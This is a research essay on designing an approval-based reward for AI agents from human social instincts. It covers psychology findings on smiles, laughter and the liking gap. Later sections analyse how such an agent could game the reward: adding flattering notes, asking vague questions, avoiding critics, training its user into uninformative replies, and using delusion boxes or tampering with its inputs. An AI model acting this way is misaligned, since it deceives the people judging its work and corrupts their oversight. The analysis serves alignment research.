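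Touch is the only one of these cues known to have something like a dedicated sensor. Certain nerve fibres in hairy skin fire most when stroked at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second, and people rate those speeds as the most pleasant. A genome could connect these fibres to reward as easily as it connects the taste of sugar to reward. But the fibres respond just as well to a motorised brush, which researchers usually use to test them.

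The best evidence on laughter is about producing it. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt observed that children born deaf and blind laugh, even though they cannot have copied others. This does not show that hearing laughter is innately pleasant.

### How well the cues indicate approval

Faces and direct gaze indicate almost nothing about approval, since an angry boss also looks straight at an employee. Evidence of what the other person feels has to come from the remaining cues, smiles and laughter.

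How well a smile indicates pleasure depends on how often people smile when they are pleased and how often they smile for other reasons. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on reading emotions from faces and concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals. The same facial movements can also accompany different emotions. A designer can therefore treat a smile as evidence of pleasure, but not as a direct measurement of it.

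Experiments have shown that many people can deliberately tighten the muscle around their eyes when they smile, so this popular sign of real pleasure can be faked. The nineteenth-century neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, who linked the tightening to real pleasure, thought that people could not do it at will. In 2021 Jeffrey Girard and colleagues analysed 751 smiles from 136 people doing tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain. Tightened eyes gave some information about how good the people said they felt, but other features of the smile already provided it, and its value depended heavily on the situation. Observers treated tightened eyes as stronger evidence of pleasure than they were, and a recognizer trained on observers' labels would probably make the same mistake.

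Laughter is only slightly harder to fake convincingly. Gregory Bryant and colleagues played 36 laughs to 884 people from 21 societies and asked whether each was real or fake. Some of the laughs came from women in natural conversation, and other women produced the rest on request. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% depending on the society, compared with 50% for guessing. If half of the laughs an agent hears are genuine and it is equally likely to misjudge either kind, 31 of every 100 laughs it accepts as genuine will be fake at 69% accuracy, and 44 will be fake at 56%. Sound features linked to arousal guided listeners' judgements in much the same way in every society, so a programmer could at least specify what to measure. However, even a genuine laugh may not show approval, because the person may be laughing at the agent.

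### People born blind

If eye contact were an essential anchor, people born blind should care less than others about what people think of them. Byrnes makes a related argument in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggesting that many autistic people avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming. Their circuit would then seldom fire while someone is thinking about them, leaving them with a comparatively weak wish for admiration.

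Blind people cannot see eye contact, but they still seem to want others' approval. Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto compared sighted and blind judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Athletes who had been blind from birth raised their arms and expanded their chests after winning, as sighted athletes did, and slumped their shoulders after losing. They could not have learned these displays by watching others. The displays are only indirect evidence of concern for others' opinions, because winning also feels good in private.

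Byrnes's theory can accommodate this, because it seems to need some cue that a person is being addressed, and a voice or a hand on the shoulder can supply one. The autism explanation then needs a further assumption, such as Byrnes's suggestion that people who avoid eye contact also avoid being spoken to directly.

People who are deaf as well as blind provide a harder test. Helen Keller was deeply distressed at about twelve when people accused her of plagiarising a story. But she had lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after more than a year of seeing faces and hearing voices, so her case cannot show that touch alone is enough to start the learning.

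An anchor such as a preference for direct gaze may also develop late. In *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2021) studied babies who had an autistic older sibling. As newborns, these babies had shown no preference for face-like patterns or direct gaze. At four months they preferred direct gaze, while the comparison babies had lost interest in such simple pictures. Most younger siblings of autistic children are not autistic, so a late start may be compatible with ordinary social development.

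An AI that knows Mara mostly through email would lack nearly all of these anchors, so the live conversations in its training would matter even more.

### A recognizer for Mara and her smile

In a machine, a detector for selected people can serve as the anchor. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* compares the detector's two possible errors to human ones. If it misses people, the result is something like dehumanization, and if it responds too widely, the AI could end up caring about teddy bears. Byrnes would tune it to respond only to people, and would rely on people's concern for animals to keep animals protected.

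Suppose the AI's camera registers 1,000 faces in a week, and 100 of them are Mara's. The recognizer recognizes her 95% of the time and mistakes 2% of other people's faces for hers. It makes 95 correct identifications and 18 false ones, so 84% of the faces it identifies as Mara's are hers. If Mara is often away and accounts for only 10 of the 1,000 faces, the same software makes about 10 correct identifications and 20 false ones. Two thirds of the approval the AI attributes to her would then come from other people.

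A stricter setting might recognize Mara only 70% of the time but mistake others for her in 0.1% of cases. That gives 7 correct identifications and 1 false alarm. The stricter setting is usually better for an anchor, because a miss only delays learning, while a false alarm teaches the AI to please the wrong person.

Next comes the smile. Suppose Mara smiles 75% of the time when a report pleases her, and 35% of the time, out of politeness, when it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that a report pleases her, then:

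chance of a smile = 0.35 + (0.75 – 0.35) × *p*

| Report | Chance that it pleases Mara | Chance that she smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 67% |
| Poor | 20% | 43% |
| Poor, with a flattering note | 20% | 75% |

The first two rows show why a weak anchor can be enough. Polite smiles shrink the difference between good and poor reports from 60 percentage points to 24, but good reports still do better, so the AI just needs more examples. To tell this difference from chance (by two standard errors), it would need about 4 reports of each kind if it could see Mara's real opinion, and about 30 of each if it sees only her smiles.

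The third row shows where this fails. The flattering note makes Mara smile 75% of the time even when she dislikes the report, so the AI learns that flattery works better than quality, and more examples only make it more confident in that wrong conclusion. An anchor can still work with a lot of random error, but it fails when the agent can cause the errors.

A designer can limit the damage by using the anchor only to start the learning. If the smile recognizer permanently determines what counts as approval, its mistakes remain in the reward, but if it mainly directs the AI's attention to Mara, the AI can learn from what she does next, such as sending the flattering report back for a rewrite. Newly hatched chicks seem to learn about their mother in a similar way. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes an inborn preference for face-like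 patterns that works with imprinting, the rapid learning by which a chick becomes attached to a particular individual. The preference does not distinguish one hen from another, but it only has to keep the chick looking at a hen until the chick has learned which one is its mother.

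## Estimating which way people err about what others think of them

An agent that has learned to recognise approval may still consistently overestimate or underestimate it. Humans are the only minds with something like an approval reward that anyone has been able to test, and after a first conversation, most people underestimate how much the other person likes them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such a reward generally made agents think too well of their standing.

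### Three different errors

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether people overrate their own traits, whether they overestimate how highly others think of them, and whether they know which people like them.

Suppose Nadia rates her own kindness 5.5 on a seven-point scale and the average person's 4.8. She guesses that her friends would rate her 5.6, but they would actually rate her 6. She thinks she is kinder than average, yet she underestimates her friends' opinion of her. Her comparison with the average person may reflect *self-enhancement*, a tendency to see oneself, or one's standing with others, as better than it is. But an approval reward would depend on her guess about her friends. Psychologists call a person's belief about how others see them a *meta-perception*.

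A person's meta-perceptions can also be right on average even if the person can't tell who rates them higher or lower. In this invented case, two AIs guess how three colleagues rate their work.

| Colleague | Actual rating | Guess of an AI that adds 1 | Guess of an AI that always assumes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Tomas | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Priya | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Average error | | +1 | 0 |

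The AI that adds 1 overestimates how much its colleagues approve of its work, but it still knows that Mara likes it best. Always assuming 6 produces no average error, but the AI would then get the same reward from all three colleagues and could not use that reward to learn what any of them wanted.

### Rating oneself above average

The best-documented flattering error concerns people's own traits. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with 965,307 people, about 920,000 of whom came from five studies. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer. If the differences between the two ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people put themselves above the average. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities. In a survey of about a million American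 students taking a college entrance test, 85% thought they were above average at getting along with others.

Some of this could happen without any self-flattery, because most of a group can really be better than its average. If nine employees have had no complaints and a tenth has had ten, the average is one, and nine of the ten have done better than that. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people where they rank, since only half of them can be in the top half.

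Rankings can also mislead, because most people can reasonably conclude that they are probably in the top half, as the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011. Suppose half of all employees are well regarded and never hear a complaint, while half of the others hear one in their first year. After that year, 75% of employees have heard no complaint. Two thirds of them are well regarded, so each can correctly put their own chance of being well regarded at two thirds. In a survey, 75% of employees would place themselves in the better half, although nobody had reasoned badly.

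People also err because they think mostly about themselves when they compare themselves with others, so they rate themselves below average at things almost everybody finds hard, such as juggling. They also rate randomly chosen strangers above average, which suggests that people judge individuals more kindly than groups.

Zell and colleagues argue that these habits of attention don't fully explain the effect. It remains when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, and people will bet money on being better than others. It is larger for traits that are vague or hard to check, where people can choose a definition that suits them. In one experiment, it also grew after participants received bad news about their intelligence, perhaps because they were defending a good opinion of themselves, or just a familiar one. Neither motive shows that people overestimate what others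 think of them.

### The liking gap

The most direct evidence about approval, however, suggests that people underestimate it. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby and colleagues (2018) had 36 people talk in pairs for five minutes. Afterwards, in separate rooms, each person rated how much they liked the other and guessed how much the other liked them. On a seven-point scale, the average liking was 5.82 and the average guess was 5.17. Everyone both gave and received a rating, so the average liking given equaled the average received, and the guesses were on average 0.65 points too low.

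People still underestimated how much they were liked when conversations could run longer. When 102 people talked for as long as they wanted, between 2 and 45 minutes, they underestimated how much their partner liked them by 0.38 points and how much their partner enjoyed the conversation by 0.52. At workshops on talking to strangers, 100 people predicted that their partner would find them less interesting than they would find their partner, by 0.37 on a five-point scale. After they talked, the difference grew to 0.68. They had enjoyed their partners more than they expected, but only partly assumed that their partners felt the same.

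The partners showed how much they liked each other. Two research assistants watched videos of 15 of the five-minute conversations, and their estimates predicted how much people liked each other. The participants' own guesses were not reliably related to the assistants' estimates. Boothby and colleagues suggest that people miss these signals because they are busy criticising their own performance. In a sample of 84, people's negative thoughts about the impression they had made accounted statistically for about a quarter of the gap. The gap also varied with shyness, from 1.14 points in the shyest third of the first group to 0.25 in the least shy third. The smaller gap could not be distinguished from zero, but each third had only ten people.

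People might have been modest in their answers while privately expecting to be liked. To test this, Boothby and colleagues offered some first-year students a $100 prize for the most accurate guesses about the people they lived with. The prize made no difference, but it was offered only in the last of five surveys, in May, when the gap between expected and actual liking had already disappeared and there was nothing left to reduce. Actual liking was also self-reported, so if people rated their partners generously even in private, the real gap is smaller than the measured one.

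The students' gap lasted from September to at least February. By May they knew each other better. They had also had to decide who to live with the next year, which may have forced them to say who they liked.

Larger studies have since found the same error. *Insecurity leads us to underestimate how much others like us* (Young, 2025) describes research by Hasagani Tissera and colleagues on 2,753 people who talked with strangers in person or online. The great majority underestimated how much their partner liked them, and only a few overestimated it. The research supplement, *Evaluating the Psychological and Social Nature of Actual and Perceived Liking Gaps*, reports a gap of 0.59 points, slightly more than one standard deviation, for one set of conversations. *Liking gap(s) in getting-acquainted interactions* (Sprecher, 2025) found the gap across several studies of strangers meeting for the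 first time. The studies included more than 1,800 young adults in total, according to the blog post *First Interactions* (2025).

Tissera's team also distinguished two gaps. The *actual liking gap* compares a person's guess about how much their partner likes them with how much the partner really does. The *perceived liking gap* compares the same guess with how much the person likes the partner. People with low self-esteem or high social anxiety had larger perceived gaps, meaning they liked their partners more than they expected to be liked back, but their actual gaps were no larger than other people's. A questionnaire that asks people only how much they like others and feel liked by them can therefore detect insecurity without measuring how wrong their guesses are.

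According to *Who Will Be My Friend?* (2025), the gap seems to begin at about age five, when children become more aware of how others see them. Byrnes's eight-year-old, who thinks an indifferent adult is enthralled, would be an exception in these studies. However, the studies measured how much new acquaintances liked each other, and a child could underestimate that while overestimating everyone's interest in a video game.

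### Why guesses resemble self-ratings

Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies with 569 people. Participants judged several others and guessed how each of those people had judged them, so researchers can separate a general expectation, such as "people like me", from a belief about one particular person.

People thought they made much the same impression on everyone. Differences between the people guessing accounted for about 55% of the variation in guesses, compared with 26% when people rated others. They also hardly distinguished harsh judges from lenient ones, although some judges were harsher. Kenny and DePaulo suspect that people may know someone is hard to please and still believe that this person especially likes them. That would be an error in their own favor, but the studies did not ask people how they thought the judge saw anyone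 else.

Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people guess what others think of them mainly from how they see themselves. Across the studies, people's self-ratings correlated at least .51 with their guesses about how others rated them, after correction for measurement error. Someone who guesses this way can be right without noticing any feedback. For example, socially anxious people expected to make a poor impression, and in the two studies where this could be checked, others did rate them less favourably.

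People using this method can judge roughly how popular they are, but they are much worse at judging who especially likes them. Their guesses about how much others generally liked them correlated .47 with the truth. Their guesses about who liked them more than others did correlated only .18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Familiarity seems to help. For students who lived together, the second correlation was .35 after a week and .43 after eight weeks, whereas applicants and interviewers in mock job interviews could not tell who especially liked them.

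Knowing how popular someone is in general is a poor guide to whether a particular person likes them, because liking depends heavily on the pair. Levesque's *Meta-Accuracy Among Acquainted Individuals* found no general agreement about whom to like in 15 groups of acquaintances. The finding that people's guesses about being liked depend more on the guesser than on the partner has also held up. In Tissera's data, the guesser accounted for 43% of the variation in how liked people felt, and the partner for only 9%.

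Guessing others' opinions from one's self-view could produce errors in either direction, but in practice it seems to make people too pessimistic. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes studies by Norhan Elsaadawy and Erika Carlson in which people underestimated how favourably both close acquaintances and people they had just met saw most of their traits. The participants assumed others saw them as they saw themselves, but others saw them more positively. Nadia makes the same mistake. She can see herself as better than average and still underestimate her friends' opinion of her, because they think even better of her than she does.

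An approval reward computed this way would mostly follow the agent's opinion of itself. If Mara's AI thought highly of its own reports and projected that view onto her, it would be rewarded for reports she disliked. The direction of people's errors would then be a poor guide to the direction of the AI's, because it depends on how people see themselves, and the AI may see itself differently.

### Status and power

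People seem to judge their *status* well, meaning the respect and influence they have in a group. In *Knowing your place* (2006), Cameron Anderson and colleagues argue that people's views of their own status in face-to-face groups closely match the other members' views. Their explanation is that most people avoid claiming too much status because a group is less willing to accept someone who does. In *Punishing hubris* (2008), Anderson, Ames and Gosling found support for this in laboratory groups, real-world groups and an experiment that varied how much someone overrated their status. Status may also be easier to see than liking, because a group reveals it whenever it listens to one member and ignores another.

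Power seems to weaken this accuracy. Sebastien Brion's dissertation, *How Power is Lost*, examines *illusions of alliance*, in which people overestimate how strong their alliances are. In project teams that met over several months, people who considered themselves powerful were more likely to have these illusions. Flattery from teammates could have been the cause, since people often flatter the powerful, and a boss who takes flattery literally will overestimate how much support they have.

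Brion's second experiment addresses this possibility with *priming*, a brief exercise meant to make some team members feel powerful and others powerless. Those primed with power were more likely to overestimate their alliances, although their teammates had no obvious new reason to flatter them. This suggests that the error comes partly from how powerful people interpret others, not only from what others tell them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because many priming effects in psychology have failed to replicate.

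In a coalition game among three people with unequal power, powerful players who overestimated their alliances were more often left out of the coalition. The same thing happened when Brion induced this illusion experimentally, so the illusion probably contributed to their exclusion. In ordinary life, such a person may discover the mistake only after the others have made their agreement.

### Learning more from praise than from criticism

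A flattering error could also build up if people learned more from praise than from criticism. In 2012 Christoph Korn and colleagues tested this with people who had met face to face. Participants rated their own character traits, saw how others had rated them and then rated themselves again. They moved their self-ratings further towards the feedback when it was better than their own rating than when it was worse. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* reports no difference in this *asymmetric updating* between East Asian and Western participants. *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses*, from 2025, cites evidence that people respond more strongly to praise of themselves than to praise of someone else, so the effect isn't just general optimism about people.

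However, participants in these experiments saw what others thought of them rather than inferring it, and the bias was in what they then thought of themselves. Helming and colleagues measured both self-views and expectations of feedback in *Effects of depressive symptoms on neuronal processing of social evaluative feedback* (2025). Participants revised their self-views selectively towards feedback that was better than their self-ratings, but they did not come to expect more favourable feedback. If anything, they expected it to be more negative. Asymmetric updating might still affect inferred approval indirectly, since people base their guesses about others partly on their self-views.

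People seem to notice criticism. *Let’s Talk About Each Other* recorded electrical brain activity while participants saw how a real conversation partner had rated them. When these ratings differed from their own, the early response was stronger for negative surprises and the later response was stronger for positive ones. People may therefore notice bad news first and discount it afterwards.

People can discount bad news by blaming its source. *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* reports an experiment in which people tried to recognise emotions that actors were portraying. They rated an actor as more credible after learning that they had answered correctly, and as less credible after learning that they had not. An AI could similarly know exactly how much Mara disliked a report but decide that she was a poor judge. Its inferred approval would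 still be accurate, but her opinion would have less effect on the AI.

Researchers disagree about whether asymmetric updating shows a motive. Much of the dispute is about studies in which people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as illness, then learn how common these are. In 2016 Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues showed that the standard method can produce an apparent bias towards good news even in simulated people who have none. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected for the method's problems.

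Trait ratings can mislead in a similar way. On a scale from 1 to 8, someone who rates their own honesty at 7 can receive feedback that is at most one point better but up to six points worse. If they sensibly distrust very surprising ratings, they will give criticism less weight even without any wish to feel good. To rule this out, an experiment has to compare good and bad surprises of the same size.

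A positive bias can also arise if people become less sensitive to all feedback as their self-view improves. Deffuant, Roubin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with 1,509 people, reported in *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*. Suppose someone who deserves a 5 and rates themselves 5 receives one rating of 7 and one of 3. They move 50% of the way towards new feedback when their self-rating is 5, 40% when it is 6, and 60% when it is 4. They end at 4.8 if the 7 comes first and at 5.8 if the 3 comes first, so the average across the two orders is 5.3, which is higher than they deserve.

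| Order of feedback | Self-rating at the start | After the first rating | After the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, then criticism | 5 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Criticism, then praise | 5 | 4 | 5.8 |

The average result is 5.3, although the ratings average 5 and the person weighs praise and criticism equally at any given moment. If they always moved 50% of the way, the results would be 4.5 and 5.5, which average 5.

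*Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* (2025) discusses another possibility, that people want to keep their self-view stable. Someone with a good opinion of themselves would then resist criticism because it is unfamiliar. Studying people with a poor opinion of themselves could help separate the explanations, because they should accept praise if they want it and resist it if they want a stable self-view.

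### When the error flatters, and whether reward explains it

Errors are most likely to be flattering when people judge vague traits or hold power over those who might contradict them. They seem to be small when people judge their status in a group that punishes overclaiming, and are usually unflattering when people have just met someone. A reward could perhaps explain all three cases if it raised people's beliefs about what others think of them when those beliefs were unlikely to be tested, and fear of disappointment lowered them when a test was near. Margaret Clark, one of the researchers who described the liking gap, suggests something similar for new acquaintances in the Association for Psychological Science's *You Probably Made a Better First Impression Than You Think*. She says people are "self-protectively pessimistic" until they know whether the other person likes them.

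The explanation fits the laboratory conversations poorly. Many of those strangers had no particular reason to expect to meet again, so they had little rejection to fear, but they still underestimated how much their partner liked them. The explanation is also easy to fit to results that are already known. If reward can push a belief in either direction, the theory has to specify the direction before anyone measures it.

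A simpler claim, that an approval reward makes people overestimate approval, predicts the wrong result for new acquaintances. It could still hold if the reward slightly raised people's estimates but self-criticism usually lowered them more. To find such an effect, researchers could compare people who want approval to different degrees. Two of the studies reviewed by Kenny and DePaulo did this and found correlations of .39 and .52 between the need for approval and the belief that others liked them. But in one of the two, people with a high need for approval actually were liked more, with a correlation of .34. People who score high on this need also tend to describe themselves very favorably, and might describe their popularity the same way.

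The findings about power also fit poorly with a reward explanation. In Byrnes's theory, the size of an approval reward depends on how much is at stake, and an employee usually has more at stake in a boss's opinion than the boss has in the employee's. If reward inflated inferred approval, employees should overestimate it more than bosses do, but Brion found more overestimation among people with power. Inattention fits this better, since people who depend on someone have more reason to find out what that person thinks.

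Korn's brain scans provide the strongest hint that reward plays a part. Activity in a region at the front of the brain reflected both how rewarding the feedback was and how far it differed from the participant's own rating. This activity predicted how strongly each participant favoured good news. The correlation cannot show that reward caused the bias, and it concerns how people see themselves rather than how much they think others approve of them.

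After meeting a stranger, people guess modestly about what the stranger thinks of them. This modesty seems to come partly from self-criticism, which an approval reward alone would not supply, so a designer can't assume that an AI with such a reward will be as modest in its guesses.

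## Keeping the reward from distorting the agent's beliefs

An AI could also overrate its standing because the reward itself pulls its beliefs in that direction. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward fires when the agent believes that someone approves of it.
2. Reward strengthens whatever came just before it, including thoughts.
3. Some thoughts change what the agent believes about other people's opinions.
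4. The agent therefore learns to think in ways that raise its inferred approval, and drifts towards believing that people approve of it, whether or not they do.

Suppose Mara answers a report with "Thanks, got it." The AI first wonders whether she is annoyed, then remembers that she had a busy morning, and finally reasons that she writes short replies when she has nothing to correct. The last thought raises the approval it infers from her and brings a reward. The next time she sends a short reply, that explanation will come to mind sooner.

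The first two premises follow from the design of the reward, which a thought alone can trigger. The step from thoughts to beliefs is doubtful, because the AI can imagine a delighted Mara without believing that she is delighted, just as a person can imagine winning the lottery without believing they have won.

### How prediction errors hold beliefs in place

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes gives the main reply: people's world models learn from prediction errors, not from reward. Opening an empty wallet therefore corrects the belief that it is full, however much the person wanted the money. If people could believe whatever felt good, they might spend all day opening their wallets and expecting to find them full of cash.

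The same should happen with Mara. Suppose she accepts half of the AI's reports without changes, but the AI has come to predict a 90% chance that she will accept each one. Its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If it predicted 50%, the error would be 0.25, so training that reduces the error pushes the prediction back down.

This works only if Mara's opinion has consequences that the AI can observe. Byrnes notes that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. They fool themselves much more about politics, where a false belief has little effect on them. If Mara files every report without comment, good or bad, the AI can believe almost anything about her opinion without making a bad prediction.

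Feelings can also enter the world model as data. Byrnes thinks the brain treats *valence*, meaning how good or bad a thought seems, like another sense and uses it to sort things into concepts. For example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. This is sometimes reasonable, because good qualities often go together. With an approval reward, however, the reasoning becomes circular, because the AI feels good when it infers that Mara approves, and the good feeling then makes her reply seem more like a compliment.

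### Choosing what to learn from

Byrnes also describes a larger loophole. Prediction errors correct the world model using whatever evidence the agent encounters, and the agent's own decisions affect which evidence it encounters. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read fifty stories, and avoid thinking about what they are doing. Their world model will then learn the belief from the stories, and they will hold it sincerely.

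An AI that wants approval constantly chooses which opinions of its work to seek out and attend to. It can read the thanks at the top of an email more carefully than the corrections below. It can ask for comments from a colleague who likes everything instead of one who doesn't. It can recall last month's praise whenever it plans a new report. If it chooses its own colleagues, it can gradually stop working with critics. It may then correctly believe that the people around it approve, but their approval is no longer much evidence that its work is good.

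The agent can also stop thinking about something too early because the thought is unpleasant. Byrnes explains this by comparing two kinds of brainstorming. Someone looking for a way to open a coconut keeps the idea of an open coconut in mind, and because that idea is pleasant, they keep searching. Someone looking for reasons their own design might fail has to keep the idea of failure in mind, which makes the search unpleasant, so they stop at the first excuse. An AI that asks itself why Mara might dislike a report has the same problem. With experience, it may learn that such questions tend to end badly and stop asking them.

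These choices can also weaken the reward's connection to approval without making any belief false. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which another person's suffering can fail to affect someone, and Byrnes applies the same list to disapproval:

- The agent does not think about the other person.
- It thinks about them without registering them as a person, for example by treating Mara's comments as entries in a log.
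- It sees them as an enemy.
- It sees them as unimportant.
- It wrongly feels that they are reacting well.

Only the last item requires a false belief about what the other person thinks. Prediction errors give little protection against the other items, because the AI can predict Mara's complaints perfectly and still not care about them.

According to Byrnes, people still face disapproval or a friend's suffering when they could easily look away, partly because anxiety forces their attention back. A parent whose child has missed a curfew keeps imagining accidents and arrests despite wanting none of them to be true. In Byrnes's account, reward does not control this kind of attention. Anxiety holds it much as an itch does, so when the parent dismisses one frightening thought, another takes its place.

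A designer could build in a similar reflex, so that a complaint holds the AI's attention regardless of reward. But an AI that has to attend to every complaint might start to underrate its standing. Byrnes recommends gentler remedies for people, such as making it less unpleasant to be wrong and taking pride in looking for one's own mistakes. An approval reward could support that pride if the people whose approval the AI wants admire careful checking.

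### When selective evidence pays

Whether an agent gains from choosing its evidence depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Mara approves of a report. This is its *prior*, its belief before it asks her anything. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, cannot expect any question to raise that belief on average:

prior = (chance of a good answer × belief after it) + (chance of a bad answer × belief after it)

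For example, a question might raise the belief to 0.8 half the time and lower it to 0.2 half the time, which averages 0.5. If the reward is ten times the belief, the AI can expect a reward of 5 whatever it asks, so it gains nothing by seeking evidence selectively.

This changes if the reward has a threshold. Suppose the AI gets the full reward whenever its belief that Mara approves is at least 0.6, and nothing otherwise. Mara likes six of twelve reports and dislikes the other six. If the AI asks a precise question that reveals her opinion every time, it gets six rewards. If it asks "Was that all right?" instead, she says yes to all six reports she likes and, out of politeness, to four that she dislikes. She approves in six of those ten cases, so the AI's belief after each yes is 0.6, and it gets ten rewards.

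| What the AI asks | Its belief afterwards | How often it gets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 0.5 | Never |
| A precise question | 1 half the time, 0 half the time | 3 times in 6 |
| "Was that all right?" | 0.6 ten times in twelve, 0 twice in twelve | 5 times in 6 |

No question can earn the AI the reward more than five times in six, because its average belief would then have to exceed 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, which is impossible for an agent that updates correctly. The AI has not deceived itself, but the reward has trained it to ask vague questions. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed the same effect in 2011, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation a judge will see. If the AI's prior were 0.7, its best choice would be to ask nothing, because it would already be above the threshold.

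A reward without a threshold can also discourage questions if it weights disapproval more heavily than approval. Suppose the reward is the belief minus 0.5, with negative values doubled. At a prior of 0.5, asking nothing gives a reward of 0. A precise question gives +0.5 half the time and –1 half the time, an average of –0.25, so the AI does better by not asking.

A designer should therefore make the reward proportional to the belief, but this does not control how often the AI thinks about each belief. Suppose it correctly believes that Mara liked five reports and disliked five, and gets +1 or –1 each time it thinks of one. Its average reward is 0 if it divides its attention equally, but +0.5 if it spends three quarters of its time thinking about the reports she liked, even though its beliefs are accurate in both cases. Giving the reward only once for each new piece of evidence would prevent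 this, but it would also leave out much of the pleasure that people get from remembering a compliment.

### Forgetting how the evidence was chosen

So far the AI has taken into account how it got its evidence. Real agents may not. Suppose there are five good opinions of the AI's work and five bad ones. It notices all the good ones but, on average, only half of the bad ones. If it forgets this, it will conclude that 67% of people approve:

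5 ÷ (5 + 2.5) = 67%

Suppose half of people approve of an agent, and the agent notices every good opinion but only one bad opinion in five. It would conclude that 83% approve, and collecting more opinions in the same way would only make it more confident in that figure. If it instead missed half of the bad opinions and knew this, it could give each bad opinion it noticed double weight and get the correct answer, 50%.

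Learning from prediction errors makes this worse. Two thirds of the opinions the AI notices are good, so its best prediction is a 67% chance that the next one it notices will be good. That prediction has an average squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the true figure of 50%. A world model that learns only from prediction errors would therefore move away from the truth, because the error measures only how well it predicts the opinions the AI notices.

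Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose each person is equally likely to give a good or a bad opinion, and the agent asks up to three people but stops as soon as good opinions outnumber bad ones. Half the time it stops after the first person, with 100% approval. Otherwise it continues and ends with a lower figure. Over many rounds, these percentages again average 67%, although every opinion was honest and the agent ignored none of them. An agent that treats each percentage as its estimate of approval will be too optimistic.

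### Tampering with the inputs

An agent with enough control over its surroundings could manufacture its evidence instead of selecting it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The paper considers four idealised agents. An agent designed to maximise a reward signal would set the signal to its maximum, one designed to observe a certain goal would produce that observation, and one designed to predict its observations would make them easy to predict. Only an agent designed to learn about the world would avoid constant use of the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from it.

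The agent that wants reward might hesitate to use the box if it doubted that the box existed. According to Ring and Orseau, it would start using the box once its confidence that the box existed exceeded 1 ÷ (2 – *r*), if not sooner, where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that expects 0.5 would therefore start once it was more than 67% sure, if not sooner. These arguments are about agents too powerful for any computer to run, so they show which motives are dangerous but not what a particular machine will do.

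The prediction-seeking agent matters most here because its risk is easy to miss. Using prediction errors to correct the world model protects the agent's beliefs, but also rewarding the agent for small errors gives it a reason to make its surroundings more predictable. For instance, Mara's AI might persuade her to replace her comments with an automatic "Received". In the discussion under *Valence & Beliefs*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested training AIs to do well in broad forecasting tournaments to motivate them to hold accurate beliefs. This may avoid the problem if somebody else chooses the questions and the AI can't influence the answers.

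A reward that depends on beliefs gives some protection against the delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that gets a reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area, but can also stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view will reward both. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the pictures are useless, as long as its world model still tracks the real diamonds. Similarly, an AI that generated a video of Mara smiling would know that she had not smiled.

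Bill Hibbard, who proposed this solution, acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that it requires an accurate world model, but adds that an agent without one will have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is less reassuring when the reward is approval, because an AI can be wrong about Mara's opinion for months without anything happening to it.

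Everitt and colleagues also asked whether such an agent would have a reason to tamper with its own world model. As the model learns, how it represents "Mara approves" can change, and an unchanged reward function would then reward the wrong belief. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing, possibly by refusing to learn. But an agent that judges every plan by its present model, and assumes it will keep using that model, has no reason to influence later versions. This result requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly to reward the right thing.

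The result covers only what an agent would plan to do, so rewards could still strengthen a flattering habit that the agent never planned. Byrnes's theory offers some hope here, because the agent comes to want what it had in mind before the reward, which is usually Mara's approval rather than its own belief that she approves. Such an agent would object to deceiving itself, much as people refuse an addictive drug they know they would enjoy.

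That objection may gradually fade if self-deception keeps producing reward. *Reward Function Design* describes the danger of *over-sculpting*, in which continued training fits an agent's desires so closely to the reward function that the agent starts to exploit the function's errors. A designer could stop updating the AI's desires at some point, but Byrnes thinks stopping after a set time is too crude. It would also leave the AI with whatever misunderstandings it had at that moment.

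### How reward can reach the world model

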